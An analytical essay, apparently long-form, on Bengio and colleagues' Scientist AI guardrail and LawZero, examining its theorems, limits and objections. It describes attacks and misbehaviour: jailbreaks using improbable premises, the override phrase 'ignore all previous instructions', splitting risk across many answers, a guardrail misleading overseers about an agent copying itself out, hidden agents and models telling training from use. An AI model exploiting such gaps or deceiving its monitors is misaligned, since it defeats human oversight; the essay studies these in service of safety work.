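A limit on the probability of harm also requires each question to have a single right answer. A question with an impossible premise doesn't have one, just as in logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Bengio and colleagues warn that training doesn't penalise any answer to such a question, so a hidden process inside the AI could choose whichever answer influenced the world in the way it favoured.

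A premise that is merely very improbable causes a similar problem in practice. Suppose a premise has a probability of 2 in a billion, and the premise and harm together have a probability of 1 in a billion. The probability of harm given the premise is then 50%. But if the estimate for the two together is off by 1 in a billion, the calculated probability of harm becomes 0% or 100%. We can't expect a neural network to be that accurate about events it has almost never encountered.

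An attacker could exploit this by asking how to make a nerve agent in a world where nerve agents are harmless. The guardrail's estimate of harm means little under that premise, but the recipe would still work in the real world. Bengio and colleagues connect such loopholes with jailbreaks, which is one reason for the guardrail to reject these questions. They also suggest giving the guardrail extra time to work out explanations and correct its estimate while the system runs.

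Rejecting improbable premises can block legitimate questions, such as a safety engineer's question about an extremely rare accident. Any detailed description of an ordinary situation is also improbable if its probability is calculated from scratch, since few companies have exactly the same files on exactly the same computers. A simple probability cut-off would reject most detailed questions, so the guardrail must distinguish strange premises from merely specific ones.

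### From the theorem to a working guardrail

The propositions assume that the guardrail can calculate the posterior exactly, which is feasible for 1,024 theories but not for theories of the whole world. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the posterior, so that most of the computation happens during training and only a quick calculation is needed when the agent proposes an action. Bengio points out that more computing power would improve the estimates without requiring more data. In most accounts of AI catastrophe, by contrast, the danger increases as AI becomes more powerful.

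Bengio and colleagues list several other obstacles:

- The guardrail has to search for a cautious theory while the action waits. Finding the shortlist for Proposition 4.5 is much harder than estimating the posterior alone.
- A complete theory of the world would be too large to use. The guardrail may have to work with partial explanations, as people do when they imagine how a risky decision could go wrong.
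- Somebody has to turn an ambiguous rule in ordinary language into the event H. Labelling enough examples by hand is impractical, so the system might have to learn the possible readings itself.
- The estimates will contain errors, which raises the question of whether a trained predictor can be trusted.

Bengio explains that if the network wrongly rates a false theory as plausible, the guardrail only becomes more cautious. If the network has the right theories but slightly wrong probabilities, its designers can measure the error and use a stricter threshold. The serious danger is that the network rates a plausible theory as nearly impossible. Generating more theories is unlikely to reveal this error, because the network almost never generates a theory that it rates so low.

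Bengio's partial remedy is to make the network consider every theory that people have written down and discard those that conflict with the data. These theories would also tend to have higher priors than new ones, because a short reference to a published paper can stand in for a long theory. The guardrail would then miss only theories that people had missed too. This would help considerably against known dangers, such as established routes to a poison, but less against an AI that discovers something no person has thought of.

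### Does the guarantee assume what it should establish?

Even a perfect calculation fails if the true theory isn't among those the guardrail considers. In the backups example, suppose the copying program works perfectly but encrypts every copy, and the only key is stored in the backups the agent proposes to delete. Deleting them would make the second copy unreadable. None of the three theories includes this possibility, so more evidence that the program works would only lower the guardrail's estimate of the probability of harm.

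Bengio and colleagues give a simple example of how the posterior can behave in such a case. A system observes tosses of a fair coin but considers only two theories, that the coin lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. After a run of heads it becomes almost certain of 60%, and after enough tails it becomes almost certain of 40%. It keeps swinging between the two, however much data it receives.

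*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned note from 2026, argues that this makes the guarantee circular. To know that the true theory is included, the operator would have to check that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever the system might act, and the note argues that this check is the original safety problem restated. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the note under its ban on AI-written work, but the argument deserves an answer whoever or whatever wrote it. The note accepts that the theorems are genuine and considers the mathematical gaps "tractable in principle".

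The best reply is to include so many theories that nobody has to check whether the right one is there. Bengio and colleagues allow theories of any length in natural language, mathematics or computer code. They appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted principle that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation, so every known scientific theory could be written in this form. The prior favours short theories but gives none a probability of zero. Programs can also be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which satisfies another condition that the note considers a limitation.

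This answers the charge of circularity, because knowing that the truth is somewhere in an enormous set is much easier than knowing which theory is true, and the theorems show how to get from the first to the second. But the larger the set, the smaller the true theory's prior, and the smaller α has to be. With only 1,024 theories, the bandit guardrail was already close to useless at very small values of α. A short list of theories would make the guardrail more useful, but the operator would then have to defend the list, and the charge of circularity would apply again.

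Even if the true theory is missing, independent observations from an unchanging source still make the posterior concentrate on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth, so the note is slightly too harsh in claiming that there is no fallback. This doesn't guarantee a limit on harm, because a theory can predict nearly all the data correctly and be wrong about the one action that causes a disaster. The 2026 paper concedes a related point, that its safety results are relative to the posterior and leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant dangers.

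In a forum post introducing the 2024 paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one co-author agreed that obtaining a system that can calculate the posterior is the hard part, and suggested thinking of the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than "a formal proof of safety". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In such an argument, the theorem would show what follows if the true theory is included and the estimates are good, and the developer would need other evidence for both conditions.

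## What if the guardrail itself cannot be trusted?

A guardrail has to understand a powerful AI's plans to judge them, and a guardrail that capable may also be able to mislead the people who rely on it. That would be worse than errors caused by too little data or computing power. For example, the guardrail could rate an agent's attempt to copy itself to an outside server as harmless, and engineers who couldn't follow the agent's code would have no reason to object.

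A simpler guardrail would be easier to trust but also easier to get past. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards". Adding a third, still more capable AI to watch the guardrail would not solve the problem, because somebody would then have to trust the third AI.

Scientist AI is a proposed guardrail that would be capable but have no goals. The argument is that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have the intelligence, but it would output only a probability, and its training would give it no goals. It would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder to carry out a plan over many answers.

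Ordinary training can produce goals that nobody intended. Language models first learn to imitate human text, including text by people who lie or protect themselves, and then learn from rewards for answers that people like. If a company rewarded its guardrail for satisfying users, training would favour low estimates of harm, because users dislike being blocked.

Bengio and colleagues also propose that a second copy of Scientist AI check whether releasing the first copy's answer could do harm. This helps because the two copies get different questions. The first might estimate whether a compound is toxic, and the second what would happen if the user learned the answer. But the same training produced both copies, so they have the same blind spots. If the first doesn't recognise a kind of harm, the second probably won't either.

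### Separating facts from claims

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and colleagues, July 2026) describes how to train such a predictor. First, a program sorts the training data into facts and claims. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and mathematical proofs count as facts. Almost everything else is a claim, stored with its source and date. For example, the predictor learns from a record that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward", never from that sentence alone.

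To explain why somebody made a claim, the predictor has to consider whether the claim is true. Suppose a thousand web pages recommend a herb for headaches. The herb may work, or its seller may have paid for the pages. If clinical trials found no effect, the predictor should give "the herb relieves headaches" a low probability and "a health website recommends the herb" a high one. A language model that only imitates text, by contrast, learns what health websites tend to write.

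A guardrail would then treat an agent's note that "these backups are redundant" only as evidence that the agent had written it. The predictor would still have to work out whether another copy existed. The guardrail would likewise treat an order to "ignore all previous instructions" as a record of somebody's words. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, says in *The Case for Scientist AI* that this is likely to make familiar jailbreaks less effective, though the question needs more study.

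Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting must achieve but don't provide a finished method. A false measurement accepted as fact could mislead the predictor directly, so they want the program to treat most sources as claims. That leaves few confirmed facts in some subjects, such as people's intentions, which a guardrail often needs to judge. They assume that the predictor will still learn what a factual statement means in those subjects, and say that experiments should test this.

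### Training that ignores the effects of a prediction

An accurate predictor could still learn to influence events. LawZero gives the example of a Brazil player who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, and who can make that come true by playing badly. Rewarding an AI for predictions that later come true could teach it to bring about what it predicts.

Bengio and colleagues therefore fix the data before training starts and reward the predictor only for approaching the posterior, the probabilities that the data justify. Nothing that happens after the predictor gives an answer can affect its reward. Developers also can't choose among saved versions of the predictor based on how well their forecasts turned out in use. They can add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

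A rule against selecting guardrails for their effects would exclude some normal ways of improving a product. For example, a company could not try two guardrails on real customers and keep the one that drew fewer complaints. That would favour guardrails that underestimate harm, because they draw fewer complaints.

The formal version of this requirement, consequence-invariance, requires that training not favour one future over another that was equally likely from the start. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a number that moves up or down at random, where the predictor's own forecast sets the chance of an upward move between 25% and 75%. Since +10 and −10 are mirror images, a predictor that meets the requirement can't steer the number to +10 from both sides. It could still steer the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on the harmful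 outcome having equally likely alternatives. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Suppose it has to estimate the chance that a bank will fail. If it publishes 10%, customers leave their money in the bank and the chance is 10%. If it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw it and the chance becomes 90%. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so the predictor can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate code with explicit rules that people can inspect, such as a rule to prefer the forecast that leads to less harm.

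### When to withhold an answer

The same predictor also acts as the guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail compares the two on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

It withholds the answer if

logit P(harm if released) − logit P(harm if withheld) ≥ α,

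where α is a limit that the operator chooses. Here are two cases with α = 0.5:

| Probability of harm if withheld | Probability of harm if released | Added probability | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.69 | Withhold |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.41 | Release |

The guardrail releases the answer that adds 1,000 times as much risk because its rule limits how much an answer multiplies the odds of harm. With α = 0.5, the limit is a factor of e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65. The guardrail therefore rejects the first answer, which doubles the odds, and releases the second, which multiplies them by 1.5.

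The rule suits catastrophes that are very unlikely without the AI's help, because an answer that doubles the chance of a pandemic should be blocked even if that chance remains small. It works poorly when the situation is already dangerous. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance of harm if the user learns this. LawZero calls 30% "clearly much too high", so the system withholds the answer. Under the formal rule, the decision also depends on the risk without the answer. If that risk is 1%, the answer raises the log-odds of harm by 3.7 and the guardrail withholds it. If the user is so determined that the risk is already 25%, the answer raises the log-odds by only 0.25 and the guardrail releases it.

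The definition of harm matters for the same reason. If harm means a poisoning by anyone in the country this year, its probability may already be high, and one more dangerous answer will barely change it. The same answer could multiply the odds many times if harm means only a poisoning by this user. An operator could reduce both problems by setting a separate limit on how much an answer may raise the probability of harm.

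### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, so it would let through dangerous answers from a predictor that understated harm. Theorem 5.26 in the 2026 paper gives an upper bound on the chance that training produces such a predictor.

In the theorem, a predictor is dangerous if using it with its guardrail on would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with using a system that never answers. The probabilities in this comparison come from the exact posterior, not from the predictor. A_safe applies to the whole period of use, while α applies to a single answer.

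Bengio and colleagues group predictors into bands by their loss, a number that measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior. They then define two quantities:

- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' weights are still random.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times training can multiply that fraction in any band.

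The theorem states that, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

After training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C_bad times its starting value, and no band started above R_shell, so every band's fraction is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average of these fractions, weighted by how often training ends in each band, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

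With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Band | Dangerous at the start, per billion | Multiplied by training | Dangerous after training, per billion | Share of trained predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | 2 | 10 | 20 | 10% |
| Middle loss | 1 | 100 | 100 | 30% |
| Low loss | 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 60% |

The real probability is 92 in a billion. The theorem's limit is higher, at 200 × 2 = 400 in a billion, because it combines the largest multiplier with the largest starting fraction, even though they come from different bands.

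### What is proved and what is assumed

The inequality and the claim that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant are both proved. But the inequality is reassuring only if the initial share of dangerous predictors and the factor by which training can multiply it are both small enough. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start and training can multiply that share by a billion, the upper limit on dangerous predictors after training is 100%.

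Bengio and colleagues argue informally that C_bad is small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, for example if networks that understate harm happened to be easier to reach from a random start.

They argue that R_shell is small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 important replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be

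0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

This figure depends almost entirely on the mistakes being independent. A predictor that didn't recognise slow psychological harm could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason, and the fraction could then be as high as 1%. Bengio and colleagues say the calculation is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful mistakes barely affected the loss.

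The argument is even weaker when one ordinary mistake is enough to cause harm. A single wrong estimate by the guardrail can let an agent delete a company's only backups, or let a working recipe for a poison reach a user.

Using the theorem in a safety case also assumes that a guardrail based on the exact posterior would be safe. That may not hold, because even a perfect predictor will miss a danger if the data contain no sign of it. If it does hold, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result that doesn't need C_bad or R_shell. As training brings the predictor closer to the posterior, the risk from using it approaches the posterior's acceptable level. This result is easier to believe, but it doesn't rule out a dangerous predictor at any particular point before training is complete, and real training always stops short of the ideal.

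### Why nobody can calculate the limit

To calculate R_shell, researchers would have to know which predictors are dangerous, and that depends on a posterior that nobody can compute exactly. They would also need to sample about 3 billion predictors without finding a dangerous one to be 95% confident that fewer than one in a billion is dangerous. These samples would have to come from the low-loss bands, where well-trained predictors end up, but a network with random weights almost never has a low loss. C_bad is no easier, because it compares the fractions in every band before training and at every later step.

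Refuting the claim is more practical. Bengio and colleagues suggest training predictors from many random starts, grouping them by loss and red-teaming each group. Finding many dangerous predictors within a narrow band of loss would refute the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers could also test whether information that guides training, such as the direction in which it adjusts the weights, helps identify the dangerous predictors among those with the same loss. If it does, C_bad may be large. Finding nothing would be much weaker evidence, just as passing spot checks doesn't show that an AI is safe.

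### Safe answers can add up to an unsafe total

Even a perfectly honest predictor could approve a series of answers that are dangerous together. Suppose the chance of harm starts at 1 in 10,000, and the guardrail releases 20 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by just under 0.5. If the increases add up, they total nearly 10, which raises the chance of harm to about 69%.

Giving the guardrail a record of earlier answers doesn't necessarily prevent this. The guardrail can then detect that the risk has already risen, but it uses the higher risk as the baseline for the next comparison.

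One remedy is a risk budget. If the operator allows a total rise of 0.5 over 1,000 answers, each answer can use 0.0005 on average. When the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000, that raises it by about 5 in 100 million, and a neural network may not be able to estimate such a small difference reliably. The operator also has to decide what happens when the budget runs out. If it resets for each conversation, an attacker can start again with a full budget, but without any resets the service would eventually stop. Bengio and colleagues mention both resets and a running total, and leave the choice to future work.

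### The theorem does not cover misuse

The theorem addresses only misalignment in the predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude misuse of an honest predictor and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also exclude queries designed to fool the predictor, agents built on top of it, and groups of predictors that interact.

If someone stole the predictor, removed its guardrail and asked which recipe for a toxin would work, the predictor could answer honestly and still count as safe under the theorem. With the guardrail on, the withholding rule might block the answer, as in LawZero's example. But the theorem doesn't establish how often the rule would stop an attacker who had learned to word questions so that the predictor underestimated the risk.

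LawZero's July press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), states most of these limits clearly, but it also quotes Iulian Serban, who leads research and development there, calling Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". His claim goes beyond what the theorem supports. A guardrail for another company's agent has to withstand an AI that may be looking for the guardrail's weaknesses, and it can fail through honest error as well as dishonesty.

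### Objections and replies

**A short program can turn a predictor into an agent**, as the trading example showed. Bengio and colleagues reply that the goals would then be in code that people can read and audit, and that the predictor could still check each action. This is an advantage over goals hidden in a network's weights, but it helps only if the person writing the code wants the check. Bengio and colleagues rely on security measures and the law for people who don't.

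A related worry is that companies will prefer agents because agents can do more. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system could search databases and run programs without giving the predictor goals, as long as the results are used only to inform its answers and never to reward it for affecting the world. They leave the design of a full agent of this kind to later work.

**An accurate predictor may not be an honest one.** A network could represent a danger internally and still report a low probability of harm. This is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI to report what it has learned rather than what its training has taught it to say. High average accuracy gives little protection, because a predictor that gets ten questions in a million wrong is 99.999% accurate, but those ten could be the ones on which the guardrail's decisions depend.

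Bengio and colleagues require training to give significant weight to questions about harm, so that mistakes on them increase the loss. They also have the system produce explanations made of explicit statements, each with its own probability, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities. For example, a predictor that rated "no second copy exists" and "the company needs this data" as nearly certain would be penalised for also rating the deletion of the backups as harmless. This would make some lies easier to detect, but it can't reveal knowledge that never appears in the network's statements. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is only partly solved, and rely on the argument that coordinated deception is rare.

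**The predictor's best theory of the data might itself contain a hidden agent with its own goals.** In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that including such an agent would make a theory longer and therefore less probable. Ten extra bits of instructions would divide its prior by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which is a modest penalty if the theory also fits the data better. In 2026 they added that if the predictor gave substantial probability to a hidden malicious agent, it should also predict the harm that agent would do, making the guardrail more cautious. This reply works for an agent that the theory describes openly, but not for one hidden in the network's weights, so it too depends on C_bad and R_shell being small.

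### LawZero's progress

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million to speed up the work, as Fortin reports in *ALL IN 2026* (2026). The July paper proposes experiments but reports no results from a trained Scientist AI, and in November Be Giant still described the system as under construction.

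In one of LawZero's published experiments, existing language models could recognise when researchers had randomly switched off parts of their internal activity or added noise to it. Developers often switch off parts of a network this way during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use this ability to tell training from real use. That possibility matters for any guardrail that developers judge by its behaviour in tests.

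LawZero's immediate goal is more modest than a complete Scientist AI. It wants to build a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models, and hopes to work with firms such as the Canadian AI developer Cohere, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. The 2025 plan adapts a language model for the short-term guardrail, but the full Scientist AI has to start from scratch, because a language model has already learned to imitate people. If LawZero adapts a language model for its first product, the argument that dangerous predictors are rare among random networks won't apply to that product. It could still work better than current classifiers, but LawZero would have to show this by testing how many dangerous actions it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks.
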